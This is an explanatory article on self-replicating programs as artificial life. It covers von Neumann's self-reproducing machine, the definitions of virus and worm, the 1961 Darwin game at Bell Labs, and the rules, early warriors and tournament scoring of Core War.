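# Core War, computer viruses and self-replicating code as artificial life

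## What it takes for a program to copy itself and to be selected

A self-copying program produces running copies of itself, exact or altered. Programmers have written such programs since 1961, first for games in which rival programs compete for a computer's memory, and later as viruses and worms that spread through other people's machines. Some researchers have instead bred them by having a computer make random changes to a stock of programs, test the results and keep the ones that do best. Their likeness to biology made these programs an early subject of artificial life, which Farmer and Belin (1990) describe in *Artificial Life* as the study of man-made systems that behave as natural living systems do. In *Computer Viruses*, a paper for a February 1990 workshop in Santa Fe, Spafford (1991) asked whether viruses are a form of artificial life.

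Many of these programs are hard to get rid of, sometimes because their authors built them to resist deletion. Toughness can also build up without anyone intending it, but this requires more than copying. Tougher variants must outlast weaker ones and pass their toughness on.

### Programs as data

A computer's memory is a long row of cells, each holding a number. A cell's position in the row is its address. A program is a list of small instructions, such as adding two numbers, moving a number from one cell to another, or jumping to a different place in the list. The processor fetches an instruction, carries it out and goes on to the next.

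In *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, a 1946 report to the US Army, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann started from two kinds of memory, one for numbers and one for orders, or instructions. They then observed that a single memory can hold both if the orders are coded as numbers and the machine has some way of telling the two apart. In most later computers, the difference lies in how the processor uses a memory cell. Suppose that 17 is the code for "add". A processor that reaches a cell containing 17 while running a program performs an addition, but if another instruction fetches the same cell to do a sum, the processor treats 17 as a number.

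A program can copy itself with a simple loop because its instructions are stored in memory as numbers, which the loop can copy like any others. A program thirty cells long that begins at cell 1,000 can read the number in that cell, write it into cell 5,000, add one to both addresses, and repeat until it has copied all thirty numbers. If the processor then starts executing at cell 5,000, the second copy runs.

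If a program contains an instruction such as "go back to cell 1,010", its copy will jump into the body of the original. To prevent this, either the copying routine must correct every such address, or the programmer must write the instructions in terms of distance ("go back four cells"). *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (Bell Laboratories, 1971) reports that players of Darwin, the first of the games, had to deal with this problem because a copy worked only once its addresses fitted its new position.

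A program that can copy its own code can also overwrite another program's. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Digital Red Queen* that code and data share one set of addresses in the game Core War, so programs can modify themselves and nothing in memory is safe for long. Webster (2008), in *Formal Models of Reproduction*, concludes more generally that viruses are inherent in computers that store their programs in memory, as most modern computers do. This makes viruses possible, but how far they spread depends on what the machine lets one program do to another.

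### Von Neumann's solution

The theory of self-copying machines predates self-copying programs. In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine floating in a reservoir of loose parts could assemble another machine exactly like itself. It seems that it could not, because a machine that builds from a plan would need a plan of itself. The plan is one of the machine's parts, so it would have to contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

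Von Neumann's way out uses three devices. A is a constructor: given a description of any machine, it builds that machine. B is a copier: given a description, it makes a second one, with no regard to what the description means. C is a controller that sets the other two to work in the right order. Call the three together D, and write a description of D, which von Neumann labelled I<sub>D</sub>. Put I<sub>D</sub> into D, and the result is a complete machine, E. It runs like this:

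1. C sets A to work on I<sub>D</sub>, and A builds a new D, which as yet has no description inside it.
2. C sets B to work on the same I<sub>D</sub>. B copies it, and C inserts the copy into the new D.
3. C cuts the new machine loose. It consists of D with I<sub>D</sub> inside, so it is another E.

The regress never starts, because I<sub>D</sub> describes only D and not itself. The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a string of marks to copy without interpreting. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, treats this double use as the fundamental feature of the design. The chapter also explains that von Neumann worked from a description because a string of marks is easier to copy than a machine whose parts join up in every direction.

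Similarly, living cells both read their DNA to make proteins and duplicate it. Von Neumann, lecturing five years before the discovery of the double helix, compared the description to a gene and the copier to the duplication of genetic material. He noted that the comparison is inexact, because a natural gene probably holds general cues rather than a complete description of the organism.

The scheme also allows inherited change. If the description covers D plus an extra device F, the machine will reproduce and build an F as a by-product. A random change in the part of the description that covers D will usually be lethal, but a change in the part that covers F leaves reproduction intact, and every later generation builds the altered device. This mattered to von Neumann, who wanted machines whose descendants could do harder things than their ancestors. *From Idea to Reality* recounts that he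 set aside crystal growth as trivial self-reproduction and required that a machine also be able to undergo heritable mutation.

Von Neumann worked out one version in detail, on a grid of squares that are each in one of a small number of states. The machine and its description would have filled about 200,000 squares, and no one ran even a simplified version until 1995. An ordinary self-copying program needs only a few dozen instructions, largely because it doesn't have to build a constructor. The processor already exists and will execute whatever code it reaches. The program's code also serves as its own description. The copying loop copies the code as data, and the processor later executes the copy as instructions.

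### Viruses and worms

A virus is code that spreads by inserting copies of itself into other programs or into start-up code, the instructions that a computer runs when it switches on. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) gives the typical length as 200 to 4,000 bytes, far shorter than most host programs. The virus does nothing until somebody runs the host. Then its instructions run too, usually before the host's own, and alter other programs. A file of pure data cannot spread a virus because no computer executes it, but Spafford mentions text files containing special sequences that an editor carries out as commands when it opens the file.

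A worm is a self-copying program that travels between computers without needing a host program. In the early 1970s, Ray Tomlinson altered a travelling program called Creeper so that it sometimes copied itself. He explains in OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* that a worm is its own vehicle, while a virus needs a separate one, such as a floppy disk. Spafford, in *The Internet Worm Incident*, classed the program that disrupted the internet in November 1988 as a worm for similar reasons.

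Not everyone defines a virus this narrowly. Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that infects others by modifying them to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself", which is close to the definition above. But Cohen also gave a mathematical definition, and Spafford objects that it covers anything that can reproduce itself, including compilers (programs that translate other programs into machine code) and ordinary text editors. Webster adopts the mathematical definition and counts worms as a type of virus. The narrower usage is more convenient because it distinguishes between two quite different ways of spreading.

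Neither "virus" nor "worm" implies malice. In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp described the first programs called worms, which they used at a Xerox research centre to reclaim file space and deliver mail. These worms took over only idle machines and withdrew when a user came back.

### Three conditions for selection

Cohen's phrase "possibly evolved" allows a copy to differ from its parent, but does not require the differences to affect survival or reproduction. The standard reference on what natural selection requires is *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970), which reduces Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect.

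Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary and then offers two new formulations, so the wording is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists the conditions in this tradition as variation, inheritance and reproduction. Lewontin's passing remark that the principles specify no particular mechanism of inheritance is the most useful one for programs, because it means that bytes can serve as well as genes.

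An invented example shows how the conditions work together. Two variants of a program, A and B, start with 100 copies each, and every copy makes one more each day. Each night a cleaning program deletes half the copies of A but only 40 per cent of the copies of B, because B always places its copies in a folder that the cleaner often skips. On the first day both variants grow to 200 copies, and the cleaner then cuts A to 100 and B to 120. If this continues, A stays at 100 after each cleaning, while B grows by 20 per cent a day, reaching about 619 copies after ten days and nearly 24,000 after thirty.

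The effect disappears if any one condition is missing. If every copy is an exact copy of A, the population can grow or die out, but its programs stay the same. If both variants copy at the same rate and the cleaner deletes them at the same rate, their proportions change only by chance. If programs choose folders at random, some copies will still escape by luck, but their offspring also choose at random and are no safer than the rest. Perfect self-copying therefore provides inheritance, but not variation or differences in survival or copying rate.

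Variation is the difficult condition for software to meet, because computers copy accurately and most random changes to a program break it. Farmer and Belin observed that random variation in the code of 1990's viruses was almost always destructive, and that new versions came mainly from human programmers. A few viruses could alter themselves in primitive ways, but Farmer and Belin still concluded that these viruses did not evolve naturally.

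The three conditions are enough to make a population change, but the results can be dull, and how interesting they are depends a good deal on the world in which the change happens. Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian researcher, found this out before any of the games existed. *From Idea to Reality* describes his hand-drawn experiments, in which a strip of squares held small whole numbers. At each step a number n copied itself n squares along, to one side if it was positive and to the other if it was negative. When two numbers landed on the same square, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation. The strip settled into a stable, adapted state, but it still held nothing more complex than numbers. Barricelli then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby. When he ran experiments on a computer at Princeton, from 1953,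 cooperating groups of numbers formed, including parasites. He set successful groups from different runs against one another and concluded from the results that evolution had improved their ability to survive.

### What it is that persists

Persistence means continued existence despite attempts at removal, but what persists can be an individual, a lineage or a population. A dandelion that grows back from its root whenever a gardener tears off the leaves persists as an individual. So does a running copy of a program that keeps going, or restarts, when a user tries to stop it. A chain letter persists as a lineage, meaning one original and all its descendants. Most recipients throw the letter away and no single sheet lasts long, but somebody always sends out a few more. A city's mice persist as a population. Traps kill individual mice and sometimes whole families, but the city still has mice,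 partly because new ones move in.

How long a single copy lasts can be unrelated to how long its lineage lasts. A copy may run untouched for years on a forgotten machine and leave no descendants. Von Neumann's machine could not repair itself, and *From Idea to Reality* notes that almost any damage from outside would have broken it, so it could persist only through its offspring. The rules of the game Darwin gave victory to the player whose species survived, regardless of what happened to individual programs. Farmer and Belin likewise treat the ability to evolve as a property of a lineage and not of any single organism. A worm's survival for ten years is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Each copy may be difficult to remove, or new copies may simply keep arriving on machines that somebody has already cleaned.

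The main events in the history of such programs, in order of date:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1961 | Darwin, a game of competing self-copying programs, begins at Bell Laboratories |
| 1971 | Creeper travels between computers on the ARPAnet, a forerunner of the internet (OSnews) |
| 1984 | A. K. Dewdney presents Core War in *Scientific American* |
| 1988 | The Internet worm reaches thousands of machines (Spafford) |
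| About 1990 | Researchers debate whether computer viruses are alive (Farmer and Belin; Spafford) |
| Early 1990s | Polymorphic viruses appear, whose copies look different while doing the same thing |
| 2004 | Evolved champions: bred Core War programs compete with the best hand-written ones |
| 2026 | Kumar and colleagues breed Core War programs with language models |

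## Darwin, the 1961 Bell Labs game of competing programs

In August 1961, Victor Vyssotsky, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, proposed a new game to his colleagues. Douglas McIlroy wrote the program to referee it that night, and the rules were on file the next morning. They played for a couple of weeks, until another colleague, Robert Morris, wrote a program so lethal that it ended the game. The three men told this story ten years later in a letter to the editor of a computing journal and attached the original rules.

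In Darwin, the programs themselves were the game pieces. They occupied memory, killed one another and copied themselves into the space this freed.

### The arena and the umpire

Darwin ran on an IBM 7090 mainframe, in a section of memory called the arena, which was usually 10,000 cells long. Each program was called an organism, and all of one player's programs made up a species. The player chose one length, one starting point for execution, and one set of up to 20 protected cells for the whole species, but the rest of the code could differ between organisms.

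At the start, each player could fill up to 2,000 cells, or somewhat fewer in games with more than two players. A player whose organisms took up 40 cells each could therefore start a two-player game with 50 of them. The umpire placed all the organisms pseudo-randomly in the arena and started one of the smallest.

The umpire sat outside the arena and kept a record of which species occupied which cells and which cells had protection. An organism dealt with the rest of the arena through three calls to it:

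- Probe asks about one cell. The umpire replies with the number of the species there, or zero if the cell is empty. It also gives the limits of the free space around that cell, counting the occupant's own cells as free.
- Kill destroys the organism at a cell that the caller has just probed, whatever its species.
- Claim reserves room for a new copy within the limits that a probe has returned.

Probing was the dangerous step, because if the cell was protected, the umpire gave no answer and control passed at once to the organism that owned it. That organism then ran until it probed a protected cell itself. Organisms did not alternate, so one that avoided protected cells could go on killing and copying indefinitely. An organism that had lost control had to wait until another probed one of its protected cells. A player won when every other species was extinct.

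The umpire kept a record of which cells were protected, but the 7090 executed the organisms directly, and its hardware let them overwrite anything in memory. McIlroy could have had the umpire interpret and check each instruction first, but the players estimated that this would make the game 20 or 30 times slower. They relied on honesty instead, and circulated all the programs after each round. An author lost the game if their organism got stuck in a loop or damaged cells illegally. A game took less than a minute to run, but setting one up meant assembling part of the deck of punched cards by hand, because the 7090's normal loading program was not designed to scatter dozens of tiny programs through memory.

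### Shells, sexes and the cost of length

The smallest organism that could search the arena, kill and reproduce took about 30 instructions, most of them for searching and copying. Vyssotsky found a way to move the code and correct its addresses in a five-instruction loop, and everyone adopted it.

The number of protected cells stayed the same however long a program grew, so adding instructions for more elaborate behaviour left more of the program open to attack. With 20 protected cells, a 30-cell program could protect two-thirds of its length, but a 40-cell program could protect only half.

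McIlroy went to the other extreme and wrote a creature only 15 cells long that could probe and kill but not reproduce. The original limit allowed all 15 cells to be protected, so any organism that probed the creature would lose control to it, and nothing could kill it. The players had to lower the limit. Even so, the creature won a few rounds while its opponents were still searching badly. The starting rules probably helped, because 133 such creatures fit into 2,000 cells and the smallest organism in the arena moved first.

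The 1971 letter calls McIlroy's creature a "virus", in quotation marks, and the 1972 journal column based on the letter repeats the word. In *The Early History of Computer Viruses*, O'Reilly reports having seen no earlier publication than that column that used "virus" in connection with self-replicating software. But the creature did not replicate, and the word seems to have referred to its small size and hard shell.

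Another experiment divided a species into two sexes, one to search and destroy and the other to reproduce both. It failed because each sex needed so much code to find the other that it took up nearly as much space as an organism that did everything. An enemy could also wipe out the species by killing all the members of one sex.

### How Morris's program searched

Morris's winner was 44 cells long. What made it so effective was the way it chose where to probe.

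Suppose that there is an empty stretch from cell 3,100 to cell 3,249, and that an enemy 40 cells long begins at 3,250. Probing the empty stretch is safe, and the umpire's reply reveals where it stops, which is also where the enemy starts. Morris's program then did the following:

1. It picked a small whole number, say 7, and probed that far into the enemy, at cell 3,257. This number is the offset.
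2. If the umpire answered, the cell had no protection. The program killed the enemy and kept the offset for the next organism it came across.
3. If the cell had protection, the program lost control. When it next got control back, it changed its offset.
4. When it reproduced, it gave the new copy an offset that had worked.

The third step needs hardly any code because an organism that obeyed the rules lost control only by probing a protected cell. If it was starting up again after an earlier run, its last probe must have hit a protected cell.

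Keeping a successful offset helped because all members of a species had the same protected cells. Against the 40-cell enemy with 20 protected cells, a program that probes a random cell each time fails half the time. On average it kills one enemy before it loses control, and its chance of killing ten in a row is 1 in 1,024. A program that keeps a successful offset has the same even chance on its first probe. But if offset 7 is safe in one enemy, it is safe in every member of that species, so every later probe there succeeds. Against a single opposing species, such a program could in principle clear the arena without losing control, as long as it avoided the protected cells of its own relatives.

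A player could make the first success harder by putting all 20 protected cells at the front of the organism. Offsets from 0 to 19 would then fail, and a program that tried only small numbers might lose control many times before it found an unprotected cell. Each loss could be fatal, since other organisms would be hunting in the meantime. But one success was enough to expose the whole species. This also explains why the players saw Morris's program become more deadly as the enemy became more numerous, since a crowded arena offered more targets of a kind that the program could already kill.

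A new copy started with an offset that had already worked, so it did not have to repeat the search. Offspring therefore inherited something an ancestor had learned during its run. Animals do not normally pass on what they learn through their genes, but a program can copy a number that changed while it was running directly into its offspring.

The offsets also met the three conditions for selection, since they varied between organisms, affected which organisms survived and reproduced, and were inherited. Morris designed the search, but which offsets became common in a round depended on which enemies happened to be in the arena. This mixture of design and selection makes it harder to say where a program's toughness came from.

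Nothing else in the game evolved in this way. The rules, titled "A Game of Survival and (Hopefully) Evolution", provided for players to study one another's programs after each game and alter their strategies "in an intelligent fashion". The species improved from one game to the next because people rewrote them, and the rules made no provision for random changes to the code.

### Population swings and the end of the game

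In some rounds, several of Morris's species competed against one another, each with a different pattern of protected cells. Their populations rose and fell in rotation. If species A grew at the expense of species B, it became vulnerable to species C, and so on.

The likely reason is that an offset is more useful when it can kill more organisms. While B is common, members of A with an offset suited to B multiply. A then becomes the most common target, and any member of C that finds a gap in A's protection can kill many organisms, as can its offspring. An offset that works on B may not work on C, because C has its protected cells in different places. Being common therefore puts a species at risk, even if it has just been winning. Core War players later encountered a related pattern in intransitive contests, where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

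Outside these rounds, the players had little left to compete for. Morris had "cleaned up", as the letter puts it, and the game stopped. According to the letter, the game would become interesting again if the umpire introduced a little randomness, which it could do in several ways.

This might work because Morris's search depended on the umpire always returning the same result for the same probe. Suppose the umpire passed control to the victim on one probe in ten, chosen at random, regardless of protection. A program with a perfect offset would then kill nine enemies on average before losing control, where previously it could have continued without limit. Worse, losing control would no longer prove that the offset was bad, so Morris's program would discard good offsets and have to search again. A better program would need a way to tell bad luck from a bad offset.

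The authors also imagined that players might write searches that recognised more elaborate patterns, and that opponents might respond with cryptography. The rules already allowed an organism to read any cell in the arena, including its enemies' code, so a search could examine that code and opponents had a reason to disguise it. Viruses and antivirus programs later went through a similar exchange.

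Other people wrote versions of Darwin after the original players lost interest. The journal column about the game appeared under the name Aleph-Null, whom Corderoy (2022), in *Aleph Null in Software Practice & Experience*, identifies as the British programmer Richard Parkins. According to a Core War site's page on *Darwin*, Aleph-Null wrote a separate umpire for the Titan computer at Cambridge, and the column inspired other versions, including one at Iowa State University. Another programmer released a version for modern processors in 2019.

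### Who invented it

Vyssotsky came up with the idea. McIlroy wrote the umpire and the 15-cell creature, and Morris wrote the program that won. McIlroy has been consistent about this. In a message that Dan C. (2022) quotes on a Unix history mailing list, he lists Darwin among Vyssotsky's inventions, and his Dartmouth College biography, *M. Douglas McIlroy*, says only that he "coauthored" it.

Reference works have often misidentified Darwin's inventors and the computer it ran on. FOLDOC's *Core War* (1998), an entry in an online computing dictionary, names Dennis Ritchie, who later created the C programming language, in place of McIlroy and puts the game on a PDP-1. An early version of *Core Wars* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, makes the same two mistakes. Ritchie cannot have been one of the inventors at Bell Labs in 1961, because he received his first degree in 1963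 and joined the laboratory in 1967, according to Bell Labs' *Dennis M. Ritchie*. The Jargon File had corrected both mistakes by June 2001, in an edition quoted on a Stanford page, *CORE WARS/COREWARS*, but the FOLDOC entry is still online.

Some sources also misdate the game. Kaspersky's *years 1960s* puts Darwin in 1962, and Time's *Invasion of the Data Snatchers*, a cover story about viruses, implies that it began around 1959. The Time article also calls the game Core War, the name of its 1984 successor, and describes all three players as being in their early twenties. According to the dates in Bangor Daily News' *Mathematician and cryptographer Robert Morris dies* (2011), Morris was 29 in August 1961 and had joined Bell Labs only after taking a master's degree in 1960. The players described the game to a journal in 1971, and the journal published an account of it the following year, but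 Time says they kept an unspoken vow of secrecy until 1983.

Darwin seems to have been the first game of its kind, but it was not the first world of self-copying programs. Stahl (2013), in *1960*, recalls building an earlier one as a student at Wayne State University in Detroit, on an IBM 650 with 2,000 words of memory. The world was a circle of 1,350 words. Its creatures, each 32 words long, crawled around it eating any word that was not zero, including parts of other creatures. Once a creature had eaten its own length in food, it began to leave a copy of itself behind, one word for each step forward. Each digit in the copy had a small chance of being replaced by a random digit, so this world had the mutation that Darwin lacked. Stahl made a single full run in February 1960, eighteen months before Darwin. The results were disappointing, the biology professor he approached was not interested,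 and no description of the work appeared in print until 1985.

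## How Core War works: the shared memory and the first warriors

Core War is a game between programs, called warriors, that fight in the memory of a simulated computer. A. K. Dewdney, a computer scientist at the University of Western Ontario, developed it with a student, David Jones, and presented it in *Scientific American* in May 1984. The idea came from a half-true story about Creeper and Reaper, a program that hunted down Creeper's copies.

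Core War's simulator carries out every instruction itself, so the game, unlike Darwin, does not rely on the players' honesty. A warrior cannot touch anything outside the game, so the rules can let it overwrite any cell, including the enemy's code. Core War has no protected cells, and no umpire to report which cells are occupied.

### The core and its rules

The simulator is called MARS, for Memory Array Redcode Simulator. Its memory, the core, has 8,000 cells joined in a circle, so cell 0 follows cell 7,999. Each cell holds one instruction in Redcode, a simplified assembly language, and every instruction takes one turn. MARS loads two warriors at random positions at least 1,000 cells apart, then alternately executes one instruction from each. Neither warrior starts with the other's location.

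All addresses are relative. Address 0 is the cell that holds the instruction, 1 is the next cell, and -1 is the previous one. A warrior therefore runs the same way wherever MARS loads it, and its copies don't need the address corrections that Darwin's players had to program.

Four instructions are enough to follow the first battles:

- MOV copies the contents of one cell to another.
- ADD adds a number to the contents of a cell.
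- JMP makes execution continue from another cell.
- DAT holds data, and MARS cannot execute it.

A # marks a plain number instead of an address. An @ marks the address of a pointer, a cell whose number is the distance from that cell to the one the instruction uses.

In the original game, a warrior dies as soon as it reaches a DAT. A zero counts as a DAT, so a warrior can win by writing a zero over an instruction that its enemy is about to run. If both warriors are still running when time runs out, the battle is a draw. *Corewar program source* (Kercheval, 1984), a simulator shared online that June, set the limit at two minutes.

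### Imp and Dwarf

The smallest warrior, Imp, is a single instruction, MOV 0 1. It copies the contents of address 0, its own cell, into the next cell. Execution then moves to that cell, which now holds the same instruction. An Imp that starts at cell 100 writes to cell 101 on its first turn, 102 on its second and 103 on its third. It keeps going round the core, leaving a trail of identical instructions.

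Dwarf has four cells and stays where it is. Suppose that it occupies cells 1 to 4. Cell 1 is a pointer that starts at -1, and execution begins at cell 2:

| Turn | Cell | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | ADD #5 -1 | The pointer in cell 1 goes from -1 to 4 |
| 2 | 3 | MOV #0 @-2 | A zero lands four cells after cell 1, in cell 5 |
| 3 | 4 | JMP -2 | Execution returns to cell 2 |
| 4 | 2 | ADD #5 -1 | The pointer goes from 4 to 9 |
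| 5 | 3 | MOV #0 @-2 | A zero lands in cell 10 |
| 6 | 4 | JMP -2 | Execution returns to cell 2 |

The zeros, or bombs, continue through cells 15, 20, 25 and so on, up to cell 7,995. The next one lands on cell 8,000, which is the same as cell 0, and the one after that lands on cell 5 again. They miss Dwarf on every lap because 5 divides 8,000 exactly and all four of Dwarf's cells lie between two consecutive targets.

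Any five neighbouring cells include one that Dwarf bombs, so a stationary warrior with more than four instructions must be hit within one lap of 1,600 bombs, or 4,800 turns. Dewdney put the average wait at about 1,600 execution cycles, but Dwarf takes three turns per bomb, so a randomly placed warrior would wait nearer 2,400 turns. To survive, the warrior must move, repair the damage or destroy Dwarf first.

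When one Dwarf fought another, Dewdney reported, each won 30 per cent of the time and 40 per cent of battles were draws. These odds follow from the five equally likely ways in which two Dwarfs can line up:

| First Dwarf's bombs hit the second's | Second Dwarf's bombs hit the first's | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Draw |
| MOV | ADD | Whichever hits first wins |
| ADD | MOV | Whichever hits first wins |
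| JMP | Pointer | First Dwarf wins if it hits first; otherwise a draw |
| Pointer | JMP | Second Dwarf wins if it hits first; otherwise a draw |

A hit on the pointer is not fatal because Dwarf never executes that cell. The hit resets the pointer to zero, so all of the damaged Dwarf's later bombs land on different cells and miss the enemy. Each Dwarf therefore wins half the battles in three of the five alignments, or 30 per cent overall. The draws come from one whole alignment and half the battles in two others.

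Timing matters more against Imp. Every three turns, Dwarf's bombs advance five cells and Imp advances three, so the bombs gain two cells on Imp. If they start an even number of cells behind, one lands on the cell that Imp is about to run, and Imp dies. If they start an odd number behind, one bomb lands just behind Imp and the next lands just in front, where Imp overwrites it.

If Imp reaches Dwarf first, it will probably overwrite Dwarf's code. Dwarf then jumps back to a cell that now contains MOV 0 1 and becomes a second Imp. It follows the first around the core, and the battle is a draw.

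Dewdney invited readers to find another, bizarre outcome. Kercheval's rules produce one if Dwarf runs its ADD just after Imp has overwritten the pointer. The ADD changes Imp's new copy to MOV 0 6, so the next copy lands five cells too far along, and Imp moves on into Dwarf's intact code and starts running it. Both players are now running the same Dwarf, but its bombs have shifted and can now hit it. After nearly a full lap of memory, Imp's side drops a bomb on the shared ADD instruction. Dwarf's side executes that cell next, so Imp wins.

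### Gemini and the error in its copy

Imp copies one cell at a time. Gemini, a demonstration program, copies all ten of its cells to a place 100 cells further on and then runs the copy. Kercheval's post includes the full listing, here with line numbers and shorter comments:

```
0  DAT      0     source pointer
1  DAT      99    destination pointer
2  MOV @-2  @-1   copy one cell
3  CMP -3   #9    was that the last cell?
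4  JMP 4          if so, go to line 8
5  ADD #1   -5    advance the source
6  ADD #1   -5    advance the destination
7  JMP -5         go back to line 2
8  MOV #99  93    correct the copy
9  JMP 93         run the copy
```

CMP compares two values and skips the next instruction if they differ, so the program leaves the loop only when the source pointer has reached 9. The whole process takes 50 turns.

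The error occurs because the pointers are part of the program. By the time the loop copies line 1, the destination pointer has gone up from 99 to 100, so the copy gets the wrong number. Line 8 changes the number in the copy back to 99.

Without that correction, the first copy would run normally until it tried to reproduce. It would then put its own copy one cell too far along, so its final jump would land on a data cell instead of the new copy's loop, and the warrior would die.

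Von Neumann's machine avoids this problem by copying a separate description that does not change while the machine works. Gemini copies its running code, along with any numbers that have changed during the run. Morris's program in Darwin had benefited from this effect.

Small changes to Gemini produced real warriors. Juggernaut copies itself only ten cells ahead and overwrites whatever is in the way. It wins more often than Imp because an overwritten enemy is less likely to be able to run a fragment of Juggernaut's code. Bigfoot moves by a large prime number of cells each time, which makes it hard to catch.

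### Early attempts at self-repair

Moving away works best if the warrior moves before a bomb hits it. Raidar, one of Dewdney and Jones's more elaborate warriors, used a picket on each side of its code as a warning system. Each picket was a block of 100 cells filled with ones, separated from the code by 100 empty cells. Between attacks on distant parts of the core, Raidar checked the pickets. If one had changed, Raidar copied itself to the far side of the damaged picket, restored that picket and built a new one on its own exposed side.

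This could work against Imp or Dwarf, whose attacks move steadily through neighbouring cells and reach a picket before they reach the code, but a bomb that landed directly on Raidar would give no warning.

Jones instead wrote a program that repaired itself, which he named Scanner. It kept two copies of itself and normally ran one. The running copy compared the other with itself, replaced any instruction that differed and then handed over control, so that the second copy could check the first. Scanner could not attack, and it survived slow-moving enemies only if they came from the right direction. It always treated the running copy as correct, so a hit on that copy could kill the program before it made any repairs, or cause it to copy the damage into the good copy.

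Several readers suggested that a program keep three copies of itself. Dewdney explains in *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats* (1985) that the running copy could then use the other two to find its own faulty instructions. The code that makes the comparison must still be working, however.

Dewdney also considered adding an instruction, PCT, that would protect a cell against the next attempt to change it. A warrior of n instructions would need nearly 4n turns to protect itself completely, and a Dwarf that fired twice at each cell would still overwrite it. Two readers independently found a way to attack with PCT. Their warrior protected its own bombs, so an enemy copying itself into the area could not overwrite them and would later execute one. To keep the game simple, Dewdney shelved the instruction.

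According to *Core War, a Short History* (2009), self-repair remained the "holy grail" of the game and was a subject for the later issues of *The Core War Newsletter*, which began in 1987. By then, a new instruction had provided an easier way to survive damage.

### Many processes, one share of time

The new instruction was SPL, for "split", which Dewdney adopted in 1985 after many readers had suggested something similar. When a warrior executes SPL, execution continues at the next instruction and also begins at a second address. Each running thread is called a process. In the 1988 standard (Gettys, 1988, *Core War '88*), a DAT halts only the process that executes it, and the warrior dies when it has no processes left.

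Dewdney gave each side one instruction per turn, however many processes it had, because a warrior could otherwise gain speed without limit by splitting. If one warrior has processes A1, A2 and A3 and the other has B1 and B2, the order is A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B1 and so on. Dewdney's *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory* (1987) gives the extreme example of a thousand Imps belonging to one warrior, each of which moves a thousand times more slowly than a single Imp.

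Under the same rule, a warrior's surviving processes run more often when others die. A warrior with ten processes runs each of them once every ten turns. If nine die, the last one runs every turn, and the warrior executes as many instructions as before. But it has no spare processes left, so one more hit will kill it.

A single process can also hold off many slow ones. Imp Gun is a three-instruction program that produces Imps one after another. Imp Pit has two instructions and repeatedly writes a zero into the cell just before its own code, where an approaching Imp would arrive. With n Imps, the attacker needs n turns to move them all once, while the defender can use every turn to run the pit.

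The first international tournament, held at the Computer Museum in Boston in late 1986, showed how useful splitting could be. Chip Wendell's Mice, only eight instructions long, won against 30 other entries. It copied itself about 833 cells away, then started the copy with SPL while the parent began making another. Each copy checked whether its first cell still held zero. If not, it killed itself by executing a data cell, so that an enemy Imp could not take it over.

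Mice kept making new copies of itself and did not repair damaged ones. In a typical battle with a warrior named Chang1, bombs killed some of the copies and others shut themselves down, but Mice produced new ones fast enough to survive. One copy landed on Chang1's main program and destroyed it, but Chang1 had already released enough Imps to last until time ran out, so the battle was a draw. All four battles between them were draws, and Mice took the title because it had beaten Midget, Wendell's other finalist.

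### Standards and match settings

The game's players formed a society that revised the rules. *Annotated Draft of the Proposed 1994 Core War Standard* (Strack and Durham, 1994) traces the versions from the 1984 guidelines through the standards issued in 1986 and 1988. The 1988 version has eleven instructions. The 1994 draft adds multiplication, division and remainders, makes every combination of instruction and addressing mode legal, and lets programmers specify which part of an instruction to copy or change. A beginners' guide by Ilmari Karonen describes this draft, with a few extensions, as the de facto standard.

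Strack and Durham also list the settings for the 1986 standard and for a hill, a standing contest that accepts new warriors at any time:

| Setting | 1986 standard | Hill |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in the core | 8,192 | 8,000 |
| Turns for each warrior before a draw | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Longest warrior, in instructions | 300 | 100 |
| Most processes per warrior | 64 | 8,000 |
| Minimum distance between warriors, in cells | 300 | 100 |

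Even the small difference in core size can be fatal. The original Dwarf bombs every fifth cell, and since 5 does not divide 8,192, it would hit its own MOV instruction at the start of its second lap. The version in Karonen's guide bombs every fourth cell, which is safe in both cores. The only part of itself that it ever hits is its data cell, which it does not execute.

### How a hill works

The first hill opened in 1991. Players sent in warriors by email, and a server ran the battles and returned the results. According to *Core War Frequently Asked Questions*, a standard hill has 20 residents, and a newcomer fights 100 battles against each. A win earns three points, a draw one and a loss none. The server keeps the residents' earlier results, so they do not fight one another again. It adds the new results, ranks all 21 warriors and removes the lowest-ranked one.

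A warrior's age is the number of challenges it has survived in which the newcomer won a place on the hill. On the beginners' hill, the server retires warriors at age 100, which leaves room for new players.

The scoring rewards killing opponents more than merely surviving. A warrior that draws all 100 battles against an opponent earns 100 points, while one that wins 34 and loses 66 earns 102. Hills where all the warriors fight at once use a different formula, (W² − 1)/S, where W is the number of warriors that start and S is the number that survive. With ten warriors, a sole survivor earns 99 points, but if all ten survive, each earns only 9.9.

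A warrior's place on the hill also depends on the other warriors there. Its code stays the same after its author submits it, but its score changes whenever a newcomer replaces an opponent it used to beat.

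## Why no Core War strategy beats all the others

Many warriors belong to one of three types. Replicators fill the core with running copies of themselves, bombers overwrite cells in a fixed pattern without looking first, and scanners search for enemy code and attack it where they find it. Players call them paper, stone and scissors, because replicators tend to beat bombers, bombers tend to beat scanners, and scanners tend to beat replicators. This happens because of how a warrior's processes share its turns and how hard it is to search a cluttered core.

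### How each type wins

A bomber usually destroys a replicator one copy at a time, and the surviving copies then share the dead copy's turns. If a replicator has 20 copies with six processes each, losing one copy makes the others run about 5 per cent faster. Corewar Docs' *Strategies* explains that the replicator eventually bombs or overwrites the bomber, which has no other copies.

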